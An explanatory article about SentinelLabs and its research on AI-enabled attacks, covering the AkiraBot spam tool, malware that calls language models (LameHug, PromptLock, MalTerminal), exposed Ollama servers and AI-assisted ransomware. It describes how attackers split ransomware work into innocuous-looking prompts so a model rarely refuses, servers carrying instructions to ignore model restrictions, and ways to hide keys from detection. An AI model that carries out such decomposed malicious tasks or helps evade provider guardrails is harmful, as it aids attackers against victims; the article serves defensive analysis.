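# SentinelLabs and its reports on AI-enabled attacks

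## What SentinelLabs is and how it gathers its evidence

SentinelLabs is the threat research unit of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company based in Mountain View, California. SentinelOne sells software that monitors laptops, servers and cloud systems for signs of a break-in and tries to stop one in progress. Tomer Weingarten, Almog Cohen and Ehud Shamir founded the company in 2013. It listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 and had about 2,800 employees in 2024. The research unit studies criminal gangs, state hackers and the malware (malicious software) they write. Since 2025 it has also published a series of reports on attackers who use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write prose or code in response to written instructions, or prompts.

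The company was named Sentinel Labs, Inc. until 2021, so "Sentinel Labs" in an older document may refer to the corporation rather than its researchers. The company now writes the research unit's name as SentinelLABS.

SentinelLabs publishes its reports for free. It describes itself in *About Our Team* as an open venue for its own researchers and vetted outside contributors, and promises "No sales pitches, no nonsense." Its reports often analyze a single piece of malware or a single campaign and end with "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as web domains and file fingerprints. Defenders can search their own networks for these traces to check whether the same attackers have been there. The report on AkiraBot, a spam tool, ends with more than thirty domains and as many file fingerprints. AI is only one of the unit's subjects. The late-2026 list in SentinelLabs's *The Latest Threat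 Research and Intelligence* includes attacks on refrigeration systems in Europe and the cyber side of the Iran war.

Two people are central to the AI work. Alex Delamotte is a threat researcher who previously studied ordinary cybercrime. SentinelOne's *Alex Delamotte* lists earlier reports on ransomware in the cloud and on the gang that attacked the Chilean army. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro came from the AI industry. According to SentinelOne's *Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro*, he was a senior threat intelligence analyst at Apple and then helped OpenAI start its first programme for measuring what its models could do in cyberattacks. That work contributed to the document OpenAI published about GPT-4's risks. He also set up OpenAI's grant programme for security research. LABScon's *Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro*, an older biography, places him at Salesforce after OpenAI.

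### How attackers reach a language model

Most people who use an LLM use a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, which runs on its provider's computers. Programs send prompts to the model over the internet through an API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one program use another. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Since every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can log it, refuse it, or cancel the key. Providers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they filter prompts and responses. These measures, along with checks on accounts, make up a model's guardrails.

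A self-hosted model runs on the user's own machine. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download them and run them with a free program such as Ollama. No provider can suspend the user's account, because there isn't one, and a user with some skill can stop the model from refusing requests. *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLabs's study of exposed Ollama servers, compares published weights to other software files, in that people can copy them, alter them and build them into systems that the original developer will never see.

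Criminals can use either sort of model in several ways. The simplest is to ask a chatbot for help, say with a phishing email or a piece of code, and use the answer by hand. LLM-enabled malware calls a model itself while it runs and acts on the reply. Criminals can also use an agent, which is a model with access to tools such as a command line. It plans and carries out a long series of steps with little or no human direction. Criminals can use any of these methods in a ransomware attack, in which they encrypt a victim's files, often steal copies, and demand money.

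### Four kinds of evidence

Attackers who use a hosted model leave records with its provider, but those who run a model on their own computers may leave nothing an outsider can find. SentinelLabs does not see providers' logs or attackers' screens, so its AI reports draw on four other kinds of evidence.

The richest evidence is a set of the attackers' own files. SentinelLabs's *AkiraBot* is based on archives of the spam tool's code and on the logs that the tool kept. The researchers could read the exact instructions that the spammer sent to OpenAI. They could also link archives with quite different names, because every version contained one of the same two OpenAI keys and the same login for a service that disguised its traffic. Files like these show in detail how an operation worked, but they reveal less about who ran it and what it achieved. The shared login suggests a single operator but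 doesn't identify anyone, and the logs record which deliveries the tool counted as successful, not whether they led to sales.

Researchers cannot count on such a find, so they also search shared malware collections. The main one is VirusTotal, a Google service to which people upload suspicious files for scanning. In their 2025 conference talk *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro described searching a year of uploads for the distinctive format of AI providers' API keys. They found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most of the matches were non-malicious leaks, as Security Affairs noted in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so the researchers also searched the files for prompts and used a language model to judge whether each prompt looked malicious.

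That search turned up MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to write ransomware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there is no evidence anyone ever used it on a victim, and that it may have been a proof of concept, a program built only to show that something can be done. A file in a malware collection shows that somebody wrote the program and somebody uploaded it, but not that anyone used it in an attack. The search also misses malware that uses a self-hosted model, because it looks for providers' keys and such malware doesn't need one.

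Internet scans give a much wider view. Censys, a company that maps the machines reachable on the public internet, worked with SentinelLabs on *Silent Brothers*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January 2026. Over 293 days, they recorded about 175,000 Ollama servers left open to strangers. A scan like this can establish how common a mistake is and roughly where it occurs, but not that a criminal took advantage of it. Ownership is also hard to determine, since 16 or 19 percent of the network-type labels were blank, depending on the classification method. Some open servers may also be unusable. In an earlier study, *Ollama Drama*, Censys sent two harmless test questions to 10,600 exposed servers, and only about 1,500 answered either of them.

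For evidence of attacks on real victims, SentinelLabs mostly depends on what others choose to publish. Its paper *LLMs & Ransomware* calls outsiders' understanding of how attackers use LLMs "severely limited". What outsiders know comes mostly from AI providers' security teams, and more rarely from victims who find traces of a model after a break-in. The researchers warn that people can easily mistake a handful of such cases for a revolution.

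The same report includes an example of how limited the evidence can be. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to run an extortion campaign. Anthropic did not say what language the agent had written the ransom notes in, and SentinelLabs, as an outside analyst, could not check the logs. It inferred that the language was probably English because ransomware gangs usually avoid victims in Russia and its neighbours.

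The same dependence applies to agents. *The Model Is the Malware*, a 2026 SentinelLabs report, examines four intrusions in which the attacker was an AI agent. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern*, apparently a repost of it, describes accounts that differ on nearly every detail, including whether the model defeated a security control or found one missing. Providers' disclosures are also biased because a provider can report only what it detects on models it hosts. Criminals who run their own models are largely absent from these disclosures, which affects any estimate of how common misuse is.

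### Standing and commercial interest

How others have responded to SentinelLabs' work helps show how far to trust it. The best single sign is OpenAI's response to the AkiraBot findings, because OpenAI could compare them with its own account records. It thanked SentinelOne and disabled the spammer's API key. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security, a firm that sells protection against bots, discussed the same case in *Understanding AkiraBot* (2025). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, also lists the case as *Incident 1365*, but its entry summarises the SentinelLabs report without independently checking the numbers.

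Other researchers also attend the unit's conference, LABScon, which has met every year since 2022 and now gathers in Scottsdale, Arizona. It is invitation-only and bans product pitches. Competitors have taken part from the start. SentinelOne's *LABScon Security Research Conference Unifies Private and Public Sector* (2022) lists research from Mandiant, Sophos and Cisco Talos at the first meeting. The LABScon page for 2023 lists a participant from CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, and the 2026 speakers included Mauro Vignati of the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to SentinelOne's *The World's Elite Security Researchers Head to Arizona for LABScon 2026*, a committee with members from SentinelLabs, Google, Netflix, Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins reviews the submissions. The same announcement names Censys, the unit's partner in the Ollama study, as a sponsor,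 so Censys is not a complete outsider.

The unit's reputation rests on work outside AI. In April 2026 Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the founder of LABScon, and Vitaly Kamluk, who once worked at INTERPOL for two years, described fast16, a piece of sabotage malware from 2005. It is older than Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and that most people had considered the first digital weapon. Guerrero-Saade told NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* that he had spotted the name on a list of malware, next to the remark "Nothing to see here, carry on."

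Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* explains that the malware alters other programs as the computer reads them from disk. The malware targets software for high-precision calculation and makes it give wrong results. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it also spreads through a site, so that machines across the facility produce the same errors. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a second computer there would then see nothing wrong.

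Press coverage tied fast16 to Iran, but the link is an inference. SentinelLabs named three engineering programs as possible targets, and there is evidence that Iran used one of them, LS-DYNA, in nuclear weapons work. According to SecurityWeek, however, the researchers had not yet found the exact program files that the malware targeted. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) called the technical work "extraordinary" and analysed the part of the code that tampers with physics simulations. AI was involved in the research, though not in the malware. On the podcast Three Buddy Problem, Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro discussed how it had helped them.

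SentinelOne, however, has a commercial interest in what SentinelLabs reports. It sells protection against the threats that SentinelLabs describes, and that protection is easier to sell when AI-enabled attacks look more alarming. In August 2025 it agreed to buy Prompt Security, an Israeli start-up that guards companies' use of AI tools, for an estimated $250 million. SentinelLabs staff also help with publicity. An older SentinelOne job advertisement, *Senior Threat Researcher*, asked applicants to support the company's "growing PR needs" by commenting on events in the media. SentinelLabs's intelligence also goes into a paid service, Wayfinder Frontier AI Services, which TechIntelPro describes as using Anthropic's Claude among other models. SentinelOne has since added OpenAI models to the service, so it is a customer of the two AI companies whose disclosures and cooperation its researchers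 rely on.

SentinelLabs' reports are more restrained than the company's marketing. In a blog post about frontier AI, SentinelOne wrote that the shift "plays directly to SentinelOne's strengths", and another of its posts credits its product with stopping Claude from carrying out a supply-chain attack "Globally". The unit's *LLMs & Ransomware*, by contrast, has the subtitle *An Operational Accelerator, Not a Revolution*. The unit has also published on a subject that is awkward for OpenAI, despite the company's business with it. *Agents at Large*, from 2026, is about illicit activity by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The commercial interest probably has more effect on which threats get a report than on what the reports say. A security company has little reason to publish on AI-enabled attacks that failed or never came, so its reports leave out cases that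 readers would need to judge the scale of the problem.

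## AkiraBot: spam written by a language model

On 9 April 2025, Alex Delamotte and Jim Walter of SentinelLabs described a program that had been sending advertisements to small businesses through their own websites for months. They called it AkiraBot because many web domains in the advertisements contained "Akira". The program has no connection with the Akira ransomware gang. The operation used a language model only to write the advertisements.

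The spam advertised search engine optimization (SEO), which aims to make a website appear higher in search results. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* called the service a scam and reported that it cost about $30 a month and promised a place on Google's front page. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Is Taking Spammers' Money to Pollute the Internet at Unprecedented Scale* quoted a message in which "Megan" of "The Akira Team" offered a candle company "1st Page Rankings in all major search engines" from $29.99.

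It is unclear whether customers got anything for their money. On the review site Trustpilot, SentinelLabs found many five-star reviews and an occasional one-star complaint that the service was a scam or had spammed the reviewer. The five-star reviewers had usually written one other review, one to five days earlier. The researchers suspected that the spammer had generated some of the five-star reviews, but they couldn't be certain.

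### How the tool grew

The business is older than its use of AI. The oldest Akira domain registration dates from January 2022, and the researchers found spam for the service on a website from 2023. Delamotte said in The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025) that the spammer had probably used more static text until September 2024, the date of the earliest tools that called a language model. The "Megan" message seems to date from the earlier period, since it doesn't mention candles.

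The tool's name in the oldest archive of its code is "Shopbot", probably because it targeted sites built with Shopify, a service for setting up online shops. Later versions added sites built with GoDaddy and Wix, and then contact forms in general, including those on Squarespace sites. Small and medium-sized firms use these services because they make it possible to build a site without much technical help.

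At first the bot only filled in websites' contact forms. Newer versions also posted in live chat widgets, the small windows where visitors talk to customer support. The spammer ran the bot from a control panel that showed success figures and had settings for the list of targets and how many sites to work on at once.

### How the bot wrote a message

For each site, the bot downloaded a page, extracted the readable text from its code, and used that text to produce a keyword. It then sent a template and instructions to gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The template was a general outline of the sales pitch, with gaps for the site's name and the keyword. A standing instruction to the model read, "You are a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages." The model returned a message that included a short description of the business, and the bot submitted it through the site's form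 or chat window.

A candle shop, for example, might get a message that mentioned its candles and offered to help more people find them. The owner could easily think somebody had looked at the site.

An honest marketing agency could send OpenAI much the same request, so the model had little reason to refuse it. OpenAI objected to how the output was used, telling SentinelLabs that distributing it as spam was against its policies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against this kind of misuse. A provider is more likely to catch it from patterns in an account's activity, such as a long series of similar requests about unrelated businesses.

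### Why varied text gets past filters

A simple spam filter blocks messages whose text is the same or nearly the same as messages people have already reported. A spammer who sends one paragraph to 100,000 sites therefore risks having most of the messages blocked after the first few complaints.

Spammers have long tried to get around this. *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator* (Shin, Gupta and Myers, 2011) examines XRumer, a popular program for posting advertisements on web forums. Its users could write several alternatives for any part of a message, such as "Hi!", "Hello!" and "What's up!", and the program picked one each time. Ten such choices with three options each give 59,049 different messages. But all of them come from the same thirty fragments, and the paper cites earlier work on recovering a spammer's template from a sample of the messages.

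Other software did the rewording automatically. In *DSpin*, Zhang, Wang and Voelker studied "spinning", in which a program swaps words and phrases in an article to produce thousands of versions with only "vaguely similar meaning" to the original.

With a language model, the spammer no longer has to write out alternatives or accept clumsy substitutions. The model can rewrite whole sentences in natural English, so a filter has no fixed set of fragments to learn. But the pitch stays the same, so a filter that classifies messages by topic rather than wording could still detect an offer of first-page rankings.

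The spammer also had to include a web domain so that customers could reach the sales page. SentinelLabs listed 34 domains for a campaign that targeted more than 420,000 sites. The bot rotated the domains to make filtering harder, but the spammer had to register each new one, while new wording took only another request to the model. The researchers therefore considered the domains the easiest thing to block.

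### Getting past checks for bots

Many sites use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to let people through and stop programs. AkiraBot tried to get past them mainly by making its automated browser look like an ordinary visitor's, and it used commercial CAPTCHA-solving services when that was not enough. It also sent its traffic through proxies, intermediary computers that hide where a request comes from, so its visits seemed to come from many different places.

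This part of the tool did not depend on the language model. Kaye, whose team at HUMAN Security briefly examined the bot, found no evidence that it used a model to solve CAPTCHAs or avoid detection, or that AI had written its code. The summary in the AI Incident Database is easy to misread as saying that the model also bypassed CAPTCHAs, because it describes the use of AkiraBot "plus OpenAI's chat API to generate customized SEO spam and bypass CAPTCHAs".

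The two companies' researchers also rated the tool differently. SentinelLabs called it sophisticated "compared to typical spam tools", while Kaye considered it less sophisticated than many bots that HUMAN's team regularly sees. For instance, AkiraBot ran its browser-automation software with default settings, which makes the software easier to detect. Both judgments can be right, since they compare AkiraBot with different groups of tools. HUMAN also benefits if customers believe its products already handle such tools.

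In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered AkiraBot Evades CAPTCHA to Spam 80,000 Websites*, Walter advised site owners to stop relying on CAPTCHAs to filter spam and to add challenges that require more interaction. This advice would apply equally to a bot that sent the same text every time.

### A success rate of 19 or 88 percent

After removing duplicates, SentinelLabs counted more than 420,000 targeted domains across all the bot's main log files. The archives from January 2025 recorded more than 80,000 domains as successes and about 11,000 as failures.

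The count of 420,000 targeted domains covers every archive, while the count of 80,000 successes covers only the January archives. SentinelLabs did not publish a total for successes across all the logs, and roughly 330,000 of the targeted domains have no published outcome. Press reports often put the two counts side by side, which implies that about 19 percent of attempts worked (80,000 ÷ 420,000), but that figure is best read as a minimum.

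The success rate is very different in the January archives alone, where the bot recorded 80,000 successes out of about 91,000 results, or 88 percent. This comparison is fairer but still rough, because the failures included some from earlier runs. It also covers only part of the campaign, and the rate may have been lower before the spammer improved the tool.

Both percentages come from the bot's own record of deliveries, and some of those messages may have gone straight to a junk folder. SecurityWeek nevertheless wrote of 80,000 "victims", in a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces. A message sent through a contact form normally goes privately to the site's owner and doesn't appear on the site, though Infosecurity Magazine reported that the bot had left spam content on 80,000 sites. The researchers did find examples through Google, so some of the spam was public.

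Nobody has published sales figures. If one recipient in a thousand had signed up at $30 a month, 80,000 messages would have brought in $2,400 a month. The true sign-up rate could be far higher or lower.

### One operator and two keys

SentinelLabs concluded from the two shared OpenAI keys and the proxy login that one actor was probably behind every version. People have reason to keep such credentials private, since anyone who has them can use the services at the account holder's expense. The versions also used the same websites for testing, and the copies that reported progress through the messaging service Telegram shared one set of Telegram credentials.

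This evidence is better for linking the versions than for counting the people involved, because a developer could have passed the tool to partners with the keys and logins still in it. In the logs, the tool usually ran under the Windows username "Administrator", but one archive has "Usuario", Spanish for "user", which may mean a second computer or a second person. The researchers wrote of "the author or authors".

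The researchers also noticed that one of the spam domains and a digital marketing firm's website had both pointed to the same internet host, which they called odd. Unrelated sites can share a host, so this does not establish that the firm was involved with the bot.

SentinelLabs reported its findings to OpenAI, which replied, "The API key involved is disabled". OpenAI added that it was still investigating and would disable any associated assets. SentinelLabs had found two keys, but OpenAI mentioned only one. The other may already have been inactive, or OpenAI may have worded its reply loosely. It has not publicly explained the difference.

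In its statement, OpenAI said only that it had disabled the one key and was still investigating. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had already disabled the other assets too, and Al-Sibai wrote that it had disabled the creators' account.

The case also suggests that a provider's checks may not stop a user like this early. The spammer was using OpenAI's models by September 2024, and OpenAI did not say it had disabled the key until after outside researchers had reported it. OpenAI may have noticed something earlier without saying so, but the spammer was still able to build a very large campaign.

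### What the model added to an old trade

Most of AkiraBot's techniques would have been familiar to a forum spammer in 2011. XRumer already solved simple CAPTCHAs and could send harder ones to paid services for about a dollar per thousand. It also used proxies, reported how many of its posts had succeeded, and could insert a site's name into a message or choose a French greeting for a French domain. Shin and colleagues also described a feature, then in testing, that looked for questions on forums and copied relevant answers from elsewhere on the web, so that a fake account would seem to have a history of useful posts.

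AkiraBot used a language model to write new text about a target's website, which made personalized messages cheap enough for bulk spam. XRumer could not do this, and having people write to hundreds of thousands of sites would cost too much for a $30 service.

How much that helped the spammer is unknown. SentinelLabs reasonably wrote that the generated text "likely" helped messages get past filters, but it did not test this. A good test would have the same bot send the model's messages and the older fixed text to similar sites, then count how many of each reached an inbox and how many led to a sale. The logs do not allow that comparison. The 88 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of the generated text either, because getting a form to accept a message depends heavily on the CAPTCHA and proxy tools, which worked without the model.

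### After April 2025

The researchers expected the campaign to continue and adapt, but there appears to be no public report of new AkiraBot activity since 2025. The AI Incident Database created its entry in February 2026, and all four reports listed there are from 2025. The spammer may have stopped, or may have opened another OpenAI account or switched to a different model. The same operation would be hard to recognise if it used new domains and a new brand name.

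AI-written spam has continued without AkiraBot. In December 2026 the blogger podfeet wrote in *The Changing Shape of Spam Comments* (2026) that AI now produced all the spam comments on their site. The comments often began by praising some detail of the post, much as AkiraBot's messages began with the recipient's business. The site's filter had blocked 25,875 spam comments in six months, and only two or three a week got through. That is close to the average over the blog's 21 years, so the change in writing style does not seem to have overwhelmed the filter. This is one person's experience with one site, and the blogger judged by eye which comments came from AI.

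Language models now play a larger role in some spam. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands, a platform whose AI agents carried out useless tasks and then emailed people to beg for money. iLands has no known link to AkiraBot, which used a model only to write its messages and ordinary code to send them.

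## Malware that calls a language model, and model servers left open on the internet

Unlike AkiraBot, which ran on the spammer's own computers, LLM-enabled malware calls a model from the victim's computer and runs the commands or code it returns. In September 2025 Delamotte, Bernadett-Shapiro and Vitaly Kamluk described a way to find such programs. Their SentinelLabs report, *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, accompanied the LABScon talk.

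The report separated LLM-enabled malware from looser uses of AI. Security Affairs lists the others as fake AI apps used as bait, attacks on software that contains a model, malware that a chatbot drafts and a person corrects, and the chatbot as a "hacking sidekick" for phishing or coding. The distinction matters to defenders because LLM-enabled malware needs a working connection to a model, which they can look for or cut. Malware that was only written with a chatbot's help runs without the chatbot.

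### LameHug and PromptLock

LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, was used in a real attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported finding it in emails to government bodies, sent from a hijacked account by attackers posing as a ministry official. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian agency that runs the team, linked the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

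LameHug contained written descriptions of two tasks: collecting information about the computer and its network, and copying the user's documents into a single folder. The malware sent these descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ran the Windows commands it got back without checking them, and sent the results to the attackers. The model ran on Hugging Face, so the malware needed an access token for that site. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) concluded that the attackers had probably stolen the tokens they used. LameHug was the first malware Google's researchers had seen query an LLM in a live operation.

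The model did little that the attackers could not have done themselves. Listing a computer's hardware and copying documents takes a few standard commands, which a programmer could have written into the malware. Leaving those commands out removes some text that antivirus software might recognise. But both prompts that Google published specify the same folder for the collected data, so defenders could look for that folder instead.

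PromptLock caused more alarm, although nobody had used it in an attack. The Slovak security company ESET (2025) found it on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but noted that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that the program was a research prototype from the New York engineering school.

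The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) contains no ready-made attack code, only prompts and the software needed to run scripts in Lua, a small programming language. The program gives the model one task at a time, such as listing the files on the computer or picking out the sensitive ones. The model writes a script and the program runs it, then prompts the model to check the result and suggest corrections if the script failed. Later tasks encrypt, steal or destroy files and produce a ransom note tailored to the victim.

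The researchers worded each task as an ordinary request and used no special tricks to overcome the model's refusals. The model usually complied because it never received the whole plan. It refused a few times, including on tasks that involved destroying data.

### How the search worked

Delamotte and her colleagues started from the fact that malware using a hosted model needs an API key and a prompt. Malware authors have tended to store both in the program, so researchers can find them there even though the attack code doesn't exist until the model writes it.

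The team first wrote YARA rules, patterns that a scanner compares with file contents, to search for providers' keys. These keys have recognisable formats, and OpenAI's contain a fixed, encoded identifier. Most of the 7,000 files that Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro found this way were harmless, so a key on its own was weak evidence of malware. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* reports that the researchers narrowed the set by focusing on files with several keys, since a malware author might include spares in case a provider cancels one.

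The search for malicious prompts works even when a file contains no key, but a criminal and a security tester may write nearly the same prompt. The search found many imitations of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, but also an assistant for Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use. Other tools looked for flaws in code, inserted flaws into code, or searched for information about people.

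A careful malware developer could avoid both searches by encrypting the key and the prompt, or by having the malware download them after it infects a computer. The searches work best against developers who haven't thought of this, which probably describes many of those who were experimenting with malware that calls a language model in 2025.

The provider can also stop the malware by disabling its key, much as OpenAI did with AkiraBot's. Google similarly disabled the accounts and other assets associated with PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that contained a key for Google's Gemini model. Its author had written a function that would have Gemini rewrite the program to evade antivirus software, but had left the function inactive. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

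Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because cancelling one also cuts off its rightful owner, and the attackers can steal another. Malware can also use several providers. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it chooses an action and can carry on if one is unavailable. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) notes that the public sample has only dummy credentials and that Cisco Talos, the research group that analysed it, has not confirmed its use in an attack.

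### MalTerminal and its probable author

The search's best-known find, MalTerminal, is a Windows program that lets its user choose "ransomware" or "reverse shell" from a menu. GPT-4 then writes the code. A reverse shell connects a victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. The researchers also found related scripts, some of which did the same job. Another script, FalconShield, used a GPT model to check whether a file was malicious and, if so, write a report on it.

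An outdated web address helped the researchers estimate MalTerminal's age. The program sends its requests to an OpenAI address that the company marked for retirement in early November 2023. A programmer who started after that date would normally have used the newer address, so the researchers told readers of The Hacker News that MalTerminal was probably older. If so, it was written in the roughly eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The address is good evidence but not conclusive, because programmers often copy old code into new programs.

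By this dating, MalTerminal is probably the earliest known LLM-enabled malware. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, instead calls LameHug the first known malware to query language models in its attack workflow. Both claims could be right if MITRE means malware used in real attacks, since there is no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal on a victim.

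SentinelLabs later became more doubtful that a criminal had written the program. In December 2025 *LLMs & Ransomware* reported that "relics" in it "strongly suggested" that a security researcher or company had developed it. FalconShield fits that explanation, because a researcher has more reason than a criminal to build a detector alongside an attack tool. If so, the search's most famous find was, like PromptLock, a demonstration that outsiders came across without an explanation of what it was.

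The December report still treats MalTerminal as proof that ransomware criminals can overcome providers' guardrails. The program is reasonable evidence that someone could get GPT-4 to write ransomware in 2023, but much weaker evidence about later models, which have different training and filters.

### Can ordinary defences cope?

SentinelLabs' original report called LLM-enabled malware "a qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft". Antivirus software recognises malicious files by their signatures, which are known sequences of code, and the report argued that there may be no fixed sequence to recognise if a model writes new code during each attack. It also described the use of such malware as "still limited and largely experimental", so its larger claim was about what the technique could do rather than how often attackers used it.

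Security software monitors what programs do as well as checking for known signatures. Ransomware has to open and alter many files, whether a person or a model wrote the code, and security software can detect that behaviour. Raz and colleagues did not test whether their prototype could get past such monitoring, because their experiment excluded attempts to evade security software.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is more sceptical than SentinelLabs. Unit 42 is the research unit of Palo Alto Networks, which competes with SentinelOne. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, but its records showed signs of only 12 on customers' computers, and the company's software raised alerts for all 12. Many of the others were demonstrations, including ransomware that directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. Companies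 had uploaded some samples to test their own defences, and others were ordinary malware with an AI brand in the file name. Unit 42 concluded that existing detection methods worked, and that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

That conclusion doesn't really address SentinelLabs' argument. In Unit 42's descriptions, none of the 12 samples calls a model while it runs. Seven are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program whose author probably used a model to help write it. The most widespread sample was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations and carried a conventional backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote access. Attackers finish writing this kind of code before it reaches a victim, so it is unsurprising that ordinary detection works on it.

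The study is also less current than its title suggests, because its customer records end in June 2025, a month before Ukraine's notice about LameHug. Unit 42's strongest finding is that most AI-related malware in public collections never turned up on its customers' computers, so the number of samples is a poor basis for estimating the number of attacks. Like SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it benefits if customers believe its existing products can handle the threat.

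### Malware that needs no provider's key

A search for providers' keys would not have found PromptLock, because it used gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, through Ollama. Raz and colleagues restricted their experiments to models with published weights partly because commercial providers would have revoked their keys or suspended their accounts. Malware that uses such a model can still depend on a provider, however. Alibaba publishes the weights of the model that LameHug used, but the attackers reached it through Hugging Face.

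Malware can also use AI tools that the victim has already installed. QUIETVAULT, which Google has observed in real operations, steals developers' login credentials. It then prompts any AI command-line tools on the computer to search for more secrets, such as files from cryptocurrency wallets. It doesn't need its own API key, though researchers can still search for its prompt.

SentinelLabs expects skilled ransomware gangs to move to self-hosted models, but outsiders have no good way to count the models criminals run on private machines. In a January 2026 study, SentinelLabs and Censys instead counted Ollama servers left open on the internet, which a criminal could use without paying for hardware or opening an account.

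Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, often with no password. Scans over 293 days produced 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (reachable machines) in 130 countries.

A criminal could rely on far fewer hosts than that total. *Silent Brothers* reports that 36 percent of the hosts appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000, or 13 percent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 percent of the observations. Of all the hosts, about 5,000 combined high capability with an average uptime of 87 percent.

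The models on these servers were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and most models were compressed to run on ordinary hardware. They would be good enough to write spam like AkiraBot's, but much less capable than the best hosted models. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. SentinelLabs warned that this lack of variety could let one flaw affect a large share of the servers at once.

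Just over 48 percent of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software. SentinelLabs rated this the most serious risk, because an attacker might use such a model to read private documents or run commands. In Ollama, however, the label means that a model can write a request to use a tool, and separate software has to carry out the request. The scan could not establish how many hosts had such software connected to anything valuable, so the share that gave strangers access to an owner's files is unknown and may be far lower.

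The researchers also found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1 percent of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its usual restrictions. They could only count instructions that the servers disclosed. Such instructions are not evidence of crime, since hobbyists and researchers also use unrestricted models.

No single company can shut these servers down. A cloud company can disconnect a machine it rents out, but about a third of the servers were on telecom and home networks, where security teams usually have no authority over the owner's equipment. The developers that released the models cannot withdraw the copies either.

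### Evidence that attackers use open servers

Evidence of abuse comes from Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, rather than from the scans. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report that decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The attackers' targets included Ollama servers without passwords.

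Cohen and Fogel traced one operation to silver.inc, a website that resold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. Automated scanners searched the internet for open AI servers. Usually two to eight hours later, computers linked to silver.inc tested which models the servers offered and how well they responded. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. The attackers also found targets through Shodan and Censys, which publish searchable data on internet-connected machines that researchers also use to measure exposed servers.

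This is good evidence that criminals look for open servers and try to make money from them, but it doesn't show how many of the 175,108 hosts they have used. The recorded sessions were attempts against decoys, and many were only reconnaissance. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that link models to files, databases and other software. It is also unclear how much of what silver.inc sold came from open Ollama servers rather than other sources, such as stolen keys. Owners can protect themselves from this kind of abuse by requiring a login or returning Ollama to its default setting.

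## Ransomware and autonomous agents: has AI changed what attackers can do?

Ransomware was an organised business before language models. Gangs rent their malware to other criminals, negotiate with victims over chat, and publish stolen files if a victim won't pay. In December 2025 SentinelLabs concluded in *LLMs & Ransomware* that models were speeding up this business without fundamentally changing it. The researchers saw gains in speed, volume and the range of languages a gang could work in, but no new kind of attack. In 2026 several companies reported attacks in which AI agents seemed to do much or all of the work, which raised the question of whether that conclusion still held.

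### The case for "an accelerator"

SentinelLabs argued that criminals mostly use LLMs the way ordinary businesses do. Gangs use them to write phishing emails and sift stolen files, much as companies use them to write marketing copy and sift customer records.

SentinelLabs points to research in which LLMs did much better than older tools at finding sensitive data in languages other than English. Suppose a Russian-speaking gang steals 200,000 files from a Turkish manufacturer and wants the few hundred that would hurt the company most if they became public. A thief who knows no Turkish may scroll past a file called "Fatura" ("invoice"). A search for translated keywords will find some invoices but miss a letter about a debt that uses none of those words. With a language model, the thief can ask in Russian for every document about debts or trade secrets, and the model can pick them out from the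 Turkish text.

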